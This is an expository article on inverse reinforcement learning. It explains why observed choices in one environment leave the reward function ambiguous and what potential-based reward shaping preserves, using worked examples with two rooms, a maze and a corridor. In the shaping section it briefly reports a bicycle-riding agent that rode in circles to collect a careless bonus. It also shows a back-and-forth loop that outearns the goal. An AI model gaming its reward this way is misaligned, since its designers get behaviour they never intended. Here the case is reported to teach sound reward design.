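# Why choices in one environment cannot reveal a reward function, and what reward shaping leaves recoverable

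## Inferring a reward from observed choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. The observer knows the circumstances in which the agent acts, sees its choices and assumes that they serve some goal. The observer then looks for a reward function, which assigns a number to how much each situation or action is worth to the agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function written by a designer, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

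Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so an observer who sees every choice a person would make in one setting still cannot tell which of those functions the person has.

An environment consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its face value, and a reward two steps away counts for 81 per cent. A policy specifies the agent's action in every state. The value function gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onward.

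Control theorists and economists studied this question before it entered machine learning. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and worked back, in some simple cases, to the criterion or criteria that lead to it. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for all the performance measures under which a given control rule is optimal, and gave a full answer for a narrow class of linear systems with quadratic costs. Both works allowed for more than one answer. In the 1970s, economists studied related questions in order to infer utility functions from decisions, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning with a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents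 for Uncertain Environments* (1998). He and Andrew Ng then described the complete set of rewards that fit a given policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

### Why anyone would want the reward

Reproducing an expert's behaviour often doesn't require knowing the expert's reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, though the algorithm may never recover that reward. The ambiguity therefore does little harm when the goal is to copy a skill in the environment where the expert demonstrated it.

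Inferring a reward has an advantage over copying behaviour when the environment changes. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas's critique of econometric models, which holds that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a rule fitted to the old circumstances predicts badly in new ones. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate had varied so little that past behaviour was little guide to what Danes would do under a low one. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and calculated the outcomes of those same preferences under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on petrol, could leave most citizens better off, raise total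 revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

Rawat and Rust also describe the largest published application they know of, in which researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The researchers' model had 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Here too, the reward had to carry over to trips outside the data. Ng and Russell had argued for this use early on, calling the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pursues the same aim by looking for a reward that holds up across a class of transition probabilities. Sometimes the reward is of interest in itself, as when a researcher wants to know a person's preferences. Ramachandran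 and Amir list this motive alongside learning skills.

### The decision problem in symbols

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write an environment as $E = (S, A, P, \gamma)$, where $S$ is a finite set of states, $A$ is a finite set of actions, $P$ gives the transition probabilities and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For each action $a$, the table $P_a$ has one row and one column per state. Its entry $P_a(s,s')$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, so every row adds up to 1. An environment together with a reward function is called a Markov decision process, and the observer knows all of it except the reward function.

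A policy $\pi$ picks an action $\pi(s)$ in each state. Write $P_\pi$ for the table whose row for state $s$ is the row of the action that the policy picks there, $r(s,a)$ for the reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $r_\pi$ for the list of rewards that the policy earns, one per state. The value of following the policy from a state is the reward of the first step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads:

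$$V^\pi = r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists when $\gamma$ is below 1, so each policy has exactly one value function for a given reward.

One more quantity does most of the work below. The Q-value

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\, V^\pi(s')$$

is what the agent gets by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. A policy is optimal exactly when no such one-off departure pays in any state. It may seem that one should also check longer departures, but a policy that no single departure improves already satisfies the equation that defines the best achievable value. A standard method for solving decision problems, policy iteration, relies on this fact: it keeps making profitable one-step changes and stops when none remains.

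### Two rooms

Suppose a person can be in room A or room B. At each step the person either stays or moves to the other room, and the chosen action always succeeds. The discount factor is 0.9. Staying in B earns a reward of 1, and every other action earns 0, including moving into B.

The best policy is to move to B and stay there. Someone who stays in B forever collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so the value of B is 10. Someone in A gets no reward for the step to B, so the value of A is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Waiting in A for one step before moving yields only $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ instead of 9, and leaving B and immediately coming back also yields 8.1, instead of 10.

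The observer knows the layout, the discount factor of 0.9 and the full policy, which is to move in A and stay in B. The observer also assumes that the policy is optimal. The observer does not know the four rewards for staying in A, moving from A, staying in B and moving from B.

### The condition for a policy to be optimal

Ng and Russell turned "no one-off departure pays" into a test on the reward. They attached rewards to states, so that $R$ is a list with one number per state. A policy $\pi$ is then optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

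$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0,$$

where the inequality has to hold in every state separately.

In the expression, the matrix $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$ equals the sum $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$. Its entry for a pair of states is the expected discounted number of visits to the second state by an agent that starts in the first and follows the policy. Multiplying this matrix by the rewards $R$ gives the value function. Multiplying the value function by $P_\pi - P_a$ then gives the expected value of the next state under the policy's action minus its expected value under the alternative $a$. The policy is optimal when this difference is not negative in any state for any alternative $a$.

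Oh lays out the short proof step by step in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University. A policy is optimal if its action has the highest Q-value in each state. When the reward depends only on the state, all actions in a state share the same immediate reward, so that term drops out of the comparison. The discount factor also drops out because it multiplies both sides, leaving only the values of the next states.

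In the two rooms, with a reward $R_A$ for being in A and $R_B$ for being in B, the visit counts are

$$(I - 0.9\,P_\pi)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A person who starts in A spends one step there and a discounted total of nine steps in B, so the value of starting in A is $R_A + 9R_B$. Starting in B gives a discounted total of ten steps there, with value $10R_B$. The policy always leads to B next and the alternative always leads to A, so the condition is $10R_B \ge R_A + 9R_B$, which simplifies to $R_B \ge R_A$. The observer learns only that the person likes B at least as much as A, by an unknown margin.

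The running example has rewards on actions as well as rooms, and the immediate rewards no longer cancel. The same reasoning then gives two inequalities, one for each room:

$$r(A,\text{stay}) \;\le\; 0.1\, r(A,\text{move}) + 0.9\, r(B,\text{stay}),$$

$$r(B,\text{move}) + 0.9\, r(A,\text{move}) \;\le\; 1.9\, r(B,\text{stay}).$$

The first rules out that the person would do better by staying in A. The second rules out that the person would do better by shuttling between the rooms. Any four numbers that pass both tests explain the behaviour perfectly, and they can describe very different people:

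| Possible person | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes only staying in B (the original) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Likes A almost as much | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Likes the act of leaving B even more than staying | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Dislikes A and cares nothing for B | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not care about anything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the person stays in B even though leaving gives a reward of 1.5 and staying gives 1, because coming back takes a step with no reward. Leaving once and then returning to stay is worth $1.5 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.6$, less than the 10 for never leaving. An observer who inferred from this choice that staying is the more pleasant act would be wrong, because leaving gives the larger immediate reward. The person in the fourth row is avoiding A and has no attraction to B.

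### The feasible set

The rewards that pass the test form the feasible set of the observed policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses the term in this sense and extends it to agents who choose partly at random. The test uses an inverse matrix that the observer can compute from the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, all of which are known. The unknown rewards are only multiplied by known numbers and added together, so each pair of a state and an alternative action gives one linear inequality. Each inequality divides the space of all possible rewards along a flat boundary and rules out the rewards on one side.

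In the two rooms, two such cuts through a four-dimensional space leave an unbounded wedge. If a reward lies in the wedge, so do all its positive multiples and any weighted average of it and another reward in the wedge. Amin and Singh add a minimum and maximum reward, which turns the wedge into a polytope, a bounded solid with flat faces. These bounds keep the rewards finite but do not help the observer find the true reward inside the polytope.

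More states and actions bring more inequalities but also more unknowns, and each inequality shows only which side of a boundary the rewards fall on, not how far from it. Some reward functions in the set do little more than restate the observed choices as preferences. Cao and colleagues mention rewards that pay a positive amount for whatever action the observer saw in each state and nothing for any other. In the two rooms, that means 1 for moving out of A, 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise. Their wording allows any positive amount, but the amount cannot vary freely from state to state. With 100 for moving out of A and 1 for staying in B, the person would do better to move back and forth between the rooms. Many reward functions in the set also differ from one another by potential shaping, a systematic adjustment of rewards that leaves the best policy unchanged.

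Ng and Russell called this abundance of possible rewards degeneracy, and proposed heuristics for choosing one. These heuristics add an assumption about the person because the behaviour cannot narrow the choice further. The problem remains after a quarter of a century of better algorithms. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) drops the assumption that the observed agent is optimal, but still needs constraints to shrink the set of possible rewards and an objective to choose one from those that remain.

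### The reward that explains everything

The constant reward in the last row of the table belongs to the feasible set of every policy in every environment. If each step earns the same amount $c$ whatever the agent does, every state has the same value, $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10c$ in the two rooms. The choice of next state then makes no difference, so both sides of each inequality are equal. Since the inequalities only require the observed policy to be at least as good as the alternatives, any policy satisfies them. Algebraically, each row of $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ sums to 1, so multiplying $P_\pi - P_a$ by a list of equal values gives all zeros.

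Requiring the observed policy to be strictly better than all others rules out the exactly constant reward but still allows nearly constant ones. For example, a reward of 0.001 for staying in B and 0 for everything else makes moving to B and staying there the only optimal policy, yet it describes a person who hardly cares about staying in B.

Amin and Singh note that observing the agent in more environments cannot rule out an all-zero reward, which is consistent with any behaviour. They also show that no method can be guaranteed to detect indifference. An agent who cares about nothing may behave in any way, including exactly like someone who loves room B. A method that always recognised the indifferent agent would also wrongly classify the person who loves room B as indifferent. Amin and Singh's definition of success therefore requires a method to recover the reward, up to the choice of zero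 point and unit, only when the true reward is not constant. If it is constant, the method may return anything. This exception seems minor, because people who study an agent's goals usually have reason to think that the agent has some.

### A maze with two prizes

The ambiguity can extend beyond constant rewards and changes of unit or zero point. Amin and Singh give an example in which it concerns a basic fact about what the agent likes. An agent moves on a grid of squares, with walls between some of them, and can step in four directions or stay put. The observer sees the full policy, which is to take a shortest path from any square to a square marked x and stop there.

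One explanation is that x carries a large reward and every other square carries none. Another is that a second square, y, carries a reward too, smaller than the one at x. Where a shortest path to x runs through y, the agent takes it and collects the small reward on the way to the large one. Both explanations fit the same arrows on the map. The agent's choices in this maze cannot show whether it cares about y, because it never has to give anything up to reach y.

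In a corridor of three squares, an agent starts at the left end, with y in the middle and x at the right. The discount factor is again 0.9. The agent earns 0 per step in the starting square and 1 per step in x. It walks right and stays at x, which is optimal for any reward at y between −9 and 1. Above 1, the agent would stop at y. Below −9, the penalty for passing through y would outweigh the later reward from x, so the agent would stay at the start. An observer who sees only the walk to x therefore can't tell whether the reward at y is positive, zero or strongly negative.

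Amin and Singh call this *experimental* unidentifiability because it comes from the particular environment in which the observer watched the agent. They class the constant reward and the free choice of units as *representational* unidentifiability, which no change of environment can remove. But moving the walls can resolve the ambiguity in the maze. In one new layout, the agent's choices show that y is rewarding. In another, the agent heads for y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. That layout makes the agent trade one prize against the other, which the first maze never required.

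### Perfect data would not help

More data would not resolve the ambiguity in the cases above, because the observer already knew the agent's action in every state, without noise or gaps. Real observers see only trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and have to estimate the policy from them. Cao and colleagues treat this task as separate from the inverse problem itself. To estimate a policy, the observer counts how often the agent took each action in a state and divides by the number of visits to that state. If the agent keeps returning to every state, the estimate converges on the true policy, and the same kind of counting yields the transition probabilities. A longer record therefore reduces statistical error, but it does not shrink the feasible set of the true policy.

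The two rooms allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of ignorance if the other three rewards keep their original values and only the reward for staying in A is unknown. The observer first finds the person in B and watches for a thousand steps. The person never leaves, so the observer learns nothing about what the person would do in A. The reward for staying in A could then be anything up to about 1.11 per step. If it were higher, the person would have left B to get it. Next, the observer sees the person start in A once and move straight to B. This observation completes the policy, but it rules out only the rewards between 0.9 and 1.11. Every reward from 0.9 downward, without any lower limit, fits the complete policy, and watching for another thousand steps would not rule out any of them.

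## Reward shaping: how different rewards produce the same behaviour

Suppose someone pays a person a sum for entering a room and takes it back, with interest, when the person leaves. The person's income at each step changes, but no plan becomes better or worse than any other. Potential shaping generalises this arrangement. It assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adjusts the reward for every step from a state $s$ to a next state $s'$:

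$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potentials can be any numbers, so one reward function generates infinitely many others that all produce the same optimal behaviour.

### A device for faster learning

Ng, Harada and Russell studied potential shaping from the designer's side in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). A designer has a reward function and wants an algorithm to learn good behaviour from it quickly. If the only reward comes at the goal, the algorithm may act for a long time before it receives any. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way during training, which is called reward shaping.

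Careless bonuses can change what the algorithm learns. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen reproduces the problem in a small undiscounted example where each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, one step forward and one step back give a total of $2 - 1 = 1$. The agent can repeat this forever and collect more than the reward for reaching the goal. If each step back also loses 3, the round trip totals −2, the same as with no bonus. Potential shaping builds in this deduction, because the bonus depends only on the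 potentials of the states before and after the step.

A designer still has to choose the potential. Klassen points out that a potential equal to the value function of the best policy makes the new optimal values zero everywhere. In the two rooms, this potential is 9 in A and 10 in B. The shaped rewards are then −0.9 for staying in A, 0 for leaving A, 0 for staying in B and −1.9 for leaving B. The learner now receives the whole long-run loss from a mistake as an immediate penalty, so it no longer has to look ahead. Designers rarely know the value function in advance, but they can estimate it. For a grid in which a move goes in the intended direction at least 80 per cent of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues estimated it as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

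Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a learner that uses the potentials as its initial Q-value estimates makes the same updates as one that starts from zero and receives the shaping rewards. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the two learners also behave identically if adding a constant to every Q-value in a state doesn't change how they choose actions. He cautions against assuming the same for learners that use neural networks.

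A designer can add shaping safely because the best behaviour stays the same. For the same reason, an observer of that behaviour cannot tell whether the agent's reward contains any shaping.

### Why every policy loses the same amount

The proof adds up the shaping terms along a path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second step comes one unit of time later, so it contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The two terms in $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel, and the same happens at every later state. After $T$ steps only the two ends of the path remain:

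$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

This is a telescoping sum. With finitely many states, the potentials are bounded, so $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. Over an infinite path, the shaping terms therefore add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, regardless of the agent's actions or any random transitions.

The value of a policy is an average over such paths, so shaping changes it by the same amount:

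$$V'^{\pi}(s)=V^{\pi}(s)-\Phi(s),\qquad Q'^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

Both equations hold for every policy, including suboptimal ones. From a given state, shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's value, so it preserves the policies' ranking and the differences between their values, including how far each falls short of the best one.

A loop can contain steps with large positive shaping rewards, as Bahrpeyma stresses, but going round it cannot raise the agent's total shaping reward relative to other policies. He also describes an extension by Devlin and Kudenko in which the potential changes over time. The shaping terms still cancel if each step uses the new potential for the state the agent enters and the old one for the state it leaves. An observer who allows for time-dependent rewards therefore has more reward functions that could explain the same behaviour.

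### The two rooms with a potential

Let room A have potential 5 and room B potential 0. Under the original reward, the person earns 1 for staying in B and nothing for any other action.

| Action | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Leave A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Leave B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |

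A person who stays in B still collects 10. A person who starts in A pays 5 to leave and then enjoys B from the next step, which gives $-5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 4$. The value of A has dropped from 9 to 4, by exactly the potential of 5. The same drop appears in all four policies that pick one fixed action in each room:

| Policy | From A, original | From A, shaped | From B, original | From B, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
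| Leave A, stay in B | 9 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in A, stay in B | 0 | −5 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in A, leave B | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave A, leave B | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving B now gives an immediate reward of 4.5, more than four times the reward for staying, yet the person stays. Later penalties cancel the 4.5. If the person comes straight back, the penalty for leaving A is 5 one step later, which discounts to 4.5 at the time of the decision. If the person remains in A, the penalty is 0.5 at every step, and these penalties also add up to 4.5 after discounting. Leaving B therefore brings no lasting gain, and the person gives up the reward of 1 for staying there.

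Someone who reads the two rewards as likes and dislikes would describe two different people who act alike in these rooms. One enjoys being in B and cares about nothing else. The other enjoys walking out of B, hates walking out of A and mildly dislikes sitting in A.

They would also act alike if the layout changed, as long as the shaping still depended on which transition occurs, because the telescoping argument doesn't use the transition probabilities. Suppose the door from A jams in 80 per cent of attempts. With the original reward, trying until the door opens is worth about 6.4 from A, and waiting in A forever is worth 0. Shaping on transitions subtracts 5 for a successful exit and 0.5 for a failed attempt, which leaves the person in A. Trying is then worth about 1.4 and waiting is worth −5. Both values are 5 lower, so trying is still better. If the shaped reward instead subtracted 5 for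 every attempt, including failed ones, the person would do better to wait.

The argument depends on the discount factor. If the person discounts at 0.5 per step instead of 0.9, the original reward still leads to B, but the shaped rewards from the table lead to A. Leaving B and remaining in A is worth $4.5 - 0.5 = 4$, while staying in B is worth 2. The shaped rewards were calculated for a discount factor of 0.9, and at 0.5 the later penalties for staying in A are too heavily discounted to cancel the bonus for moving there.

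### Which additions are safe for every reward

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a term $F(s,a,s')$ does not have the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, then adding it changes the optimal policy for some choice of transition probabilities and reward function.

A bonus of 0.5 for moving from A to B, with nothing for any other step, is such a term. It doesn't change the behaviour of the original person in the two rooms, who wanted to go to B anyway. But suppose someone earns 1 for staying in A, 1.1 for staying in B and nothing for moving. Staying in A is worth 10 and going to B is worth $0.9 \times 11 = 9.9$, so this person stays in A. The bonus raises the value of going to B to 10.4, so the person now moves.

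*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that an added reward term has the same total along every endless path from a given state if and only if it is potential shaping with a bounded potential. The paper compares such a term to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends. Any other term gives some path a higher total than another path from the same state. One can then look for a reward under which the other path is slightly better, so that adding the term reverses the preference.

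The original proof had to allow for environments in which any action might lead from any state to any other. Someone who studies an agent on a grid may not know where the walls are but does know that the agent cannot jump across the map. Jenner and colleagues proved that, even with such knowledge, potential shaping is still the only additive term that preserves the optimal policies for every reward and for all transition probabilities consistent with that knowledge. Their result requires that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, there are two different actions that can lead to them.

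They also give a test that often needs only short paths. If the added term is potential shaping, any two two-step paths with the same start and end receive the same discounted total from it. In the rooms, a person can get from A to B in two steps by waiting first or by moving first. The bonus for entering B adds 0.45 to the path that waits first and 0.5 to the path that moves first, so it is not potential shaping. The term with potential 5 in A adds −5 to both. If any two steps out of the same state can lead to a common state one step later, as they can in the two rooms, then a term that passes this test for every such pair of paths is potential shaping.

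Bahrpeyma points out that the converse shows only that no addition outside potential shaping preserves behaviour under all transition probabilities. It does not show that every such addition changes behaviour in a given environment, as readers sometimes assume. This matters for inverse reinforcement learning because the observer sees one person with one reward in one environment, and cannot detect an addition that leaves behaviour unchanged there.

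### Rewards on states, on actions and on transitions

How many rewards fit the behaviour also depends on what the reward function takes as input. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes three choices in the literature. Ng and Russell defined rewards over states, and Cao and colleagues defined them over pairs of a state and an action. Skalse and Abate define them over transitions, so the reward can also depend on the resulting state. Each later form includes the earlier ones as special cases.

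Rewards on transitions bring in an ambiguity that has nothing to do with potentials. In a fixed environment, the agent's Q-values depend on the reward only through its average over the possible next states:

$$\bar r(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P_a(s,s')\,r(s,a,s').$$

Suppose the door from A jams in 20 per cent of attempts. One person receives a reward of 0 either way. Another receives 1 when the door opens and −4 when it jams, which averages $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 4 = 0$. Their Q-values are identical, so the difference in their rewards does not affect what they do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of change redistribution over next states, and proves that even an observer who knew the exact Q-value of every action could not tell the two reward functions apart.

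Redistribution also lets the rewards of impossible transitions take any value. When the doors always work, a person who tries to leave A never remains there, so a reward of a million for remaining after trying to leave would not affect their behaviour. If a door later began to jam, that reward would change their behaviour a great deal. This is one reason why a recovered reward can fail in new circumstances.

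An observer can rule out redistribution by assuming that rewards depend only on states and actions. Skalse and colleagues explain that this restriction is mostly a formality for a designer, because extra states can record what happened. But an observer who applies it to a real person is claiming, perhaps falsely, that the outcome of an action adds nothing to how much the person likes the action itself.

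The simpler forms also leave less room for shaping. When each action in a state always leads to the same next state, rewards on state-action pairs can include any potential shaping, so the table for the two rooms could list one number per action. Rewards on states are more restrictive, because both actions in a room must receive the same addition. In room A this requires $0.9\,\Phi(A) - \Phi(A) = 0.9\,\Phi(B) - \Phi(A)$, so the two potentials must be equal. Equal potentials only add the same constant to every reward; a potential of −10 everywhere, for example, adds 1. Rewards on states therefore cannot represent the person who enjoys walking out of B, and an observer who uses this form excludes that person by assumption.

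### Tasks that end

The telescoping sum leaves a term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ at the end of the path. This term shrinks to zero in a task that never ends, but it remains in an episodic task, such as a game or a trip to a destination, because the path stops after finitely many steps. It can change the agent's behaviour if the agent's choices affect where or when the task ends.

Suppose a hall has two exits. The left exit gives a reward of 1, the right exit gives 2, and the task ends at either, so the right exit is the better choice. Shaping then adds a potential of 3 at the left exit and 0 everywhere else. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left now gives $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$, while going right still gives 2, so the agent goes left. If the task continued and the agent had to remain at the left exit, it would lose 0.3 at every later step. These losses would be worth 2.7 at the moment of choice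 and would cancel the bonus from shaping, but they never occur because the task ends.

Skalse and colleagues prevent this by requiring the potential to be zero at every terminal state. The condition follows from their definition of a terminal state as one that the agent can't leave and where it earns no reward. Shaping would add $(\gamma - 1)\Phi(s)$ to the reward at each further step there, which is zero only if the potential is zero. Bahrpeyma states the requirement more loosely, saying that the term left at the end must not depend on the agent's actions and that a zero potential there is the standard way to ensure this.

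Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change an agent's behaviour when the task can end. If each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal that ends the task, the agent hurries to the goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward raises it to 1, so the agent does better to put off the end for as long as it can. In the two rooms, where the task never ends, the same addition would have no effect. An observer who sees an agent hurry towards an end it could have avoided can thus learn something about the zero point of its reward, which can't be learned from behaviour in an endless task.

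### What an optimal agent conceals beyond shaping

Shaping does not change how much worse each mistake is than the best action. An observer watching an agent that always acts optimally can see only that the alternatives are worse, not by how much. The possible people in the earlier two-room table differ in how much they would lose by making one mistake and then returning to the best policy, as the table below shows.

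| Possible person | Loss from staying in A once | Loss from leaving B once |
|---|---|---|
| Likes only staying in B (the original) | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| The original with potential 5 in A | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Likes A almost as much | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Likes the act of leaving B even more than staying | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Dislikes A and cares nothing for B | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Only the person in the second row has a shaped version of the original reward. The others choose the same actions, but shaping can't have produced their rewards, because it would have left both losses unchanged.

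Skalse and colleagues describe every reward that leaves the optimal actions as they are. Such a reward $r'$ comes with some function $\Psi$ that gives each state a number and satisfies

$$\sum_{s'}P_a(s,s')\bigl[r'(s,a,s')+\gamma\Psi(s')\bigr]\;\le\;\Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal under the old reward. The function $\Psi$ is the optimal value function of the new reward. They call the change from $r$ to $r'$ an optimality-preserving transformation.

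The condition also gives a way to construct new rewards that explain the same behaviour. We can choose any value for each state. Each optimal action must then earn the average reward that produces those values, and every other action must earn less than it would need to produce them. In the two rooms, with both values set to 0, leaving A and staying in B must each earn 0, and the other two actions can earn any negative amounts. A reward of −1 for staying in A and −1,000 for leaving B therefore fits. It describes a person who takes no pleasure in B but finds leaving it a thousand times worse than staying in A.

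Skalse and colleagues prove that a perfectly optimal policy determines the reward exactly up to these transformations. Their theorem assumes that the agent sometimes takes every optimal action, so the observer can infer that any action the agent never takes is worse. Without this assumption, the unused actions might be just as good, and a reward of zero everywhere would again fit the policy.

An environment with 100 states and 5 actions has 500 unknown rewards if each state-action pair has its own reward. If the task never ends and each state has one best action, the same information can be written as 100 state values and 400 losses from choosing a worse action. Potential shaping can change all 100 values freely but leaves the losses unchanged. Optimal behaviour reveals only that the losses are positive, so most of the ambiguity about a perfect agent's rewards lies outside potential shaping.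 An agent that chooses partly at random, making mistakes with larger losses less often, can also reveal the size of each loss.

The catalogue in Skalse and colleagues' paper contains several other transformations. The table compares them by whether they keep the optimal policies the same.

| Transformation | What may change | Same optimal policies in this environment? | Same under other transition probabilities? |
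|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | One potential per state | Yes | Yes, with the same discount factor |
| Positive scaling | One positive factor for all rewards | Yes | Yes |
| Redistribution over next states | Anything that keeps each action's average reward | Yes | Not in general |
| Optimality-preserving transformation | The value of each state and the size of each loss | Yes | Not in general |
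| Masking | Any reward on a chosen set of transitions | Yes, if those transitions are impossible | Not in general |
| Zero-preserving monotonic transformation | Anything that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero | Not in general | Not in general |

An observer cannot apply masking to every state the agent never visits, because a high enough reward elsewhere would have drawn the agent away, just as it would have drawn the person who never left B.

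A zero-preserving monotonic transformation keeps the rewards in the same order, but it can reverse behaviour. Suppose a person earns 0.8 for staying in room A, 1 for staying in room B and nothing for moving. From A, going to B is worth 9 and staying is worth 8, so the person goes. Raising 0.8 to 0.95 keeps the order the same, but staying in A is now worth 9.5, so the person stays. The choice depends on whether the extra reward in B makes up for the unrewarded step of moving there, which the order of the rewards does not determine.

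## Why ratios are the most that behaviour can reveal

Behaviour depends on more than the order of the rewards, as the last example showed. It also depends on how large one gap between rewards is compared with another. It doesn't depend on the exact values, because in a task that never ends, doubling every reward or adding 5 to each changes no choice. When rewards belong to states and the agent always acts optimally, behaviour in endless tasks can reveal only which states are better and the ratios of the gaps between rewards.

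### Ambiguity within a class and between classes

Amin and Singh prove this by considering environments other than the one the observer watches. They call two reward functions on the same states behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment, whatever its actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. All reward functions equivalent to one another form a class.

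We can now define the two kinds of ambiguity from the maze example exactly. Representational ambiguity is uncertainty about which reward function within a class is correct. Observing optimal behaviour cannot resolve it, because all the reward functions in a class lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment. For example, stating all the maze's prizes in cents instead of dollars gives another reward function in the same class. Experimental ambiguity is uncertainty about which class is correct. The feasible set of a single policy often contains several classes, but for any two of them there is some environment in which their optimal policies differ. In the maze, a reward of 0 at square y and a reward of half the main prize belong to different classes, and we can distinguish them by moving the walls.

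Amin and Singh consider representational ambiguity superficial, since members of a class are only different ways of writing down the same incentives. That is convincing for predicting or reproducing behaviour, but less so for comparing people. Suppose one person's rewards for rooms A and B are 0 and 1, and another's are 0 and 1,000. The two act alike in every environment the definition covers, so someone deciding which of them gets room B cannot learn from their behaviour who cares more.

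### The theorem and its proof

For rewards on states, $R$ and $R'$ are behaviourally equivalent if and only if there are a positive number $\alpha$ and a number $c$ such that

$$R'(s)=\alpha R(s)+c\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

This change is a positive affine transformation. The number $\alpha$ changes the unit and $c$ moves the zero point.

One direction takes a single line. An agent that follows a policy $\pi$ under $R'$ receives $\alpha$ times the old reward plus $c$ at every step, so

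$$V'^{\pi}(s)=\alpha V^{\pi}(s)+\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

The same formula applies to every policy, so the best policies remain the best.

For the other direction, we must show that for any two rewards not related in this way, some environment separates them. Amin and Singh first put each reward into a standard form. They subtract the lowest reward from every state's reward and divide by the difference between the highest and lowest, so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. A constant reward becomes 0 everywhere. Two rewards with the same standard form are positive affine transformations of each other, so only different standard forms need separating. This is easy when one of them is 0 everywhere, because an agent with that reward is indifferent between all policies, while the other agent prefers its best state to its worst.

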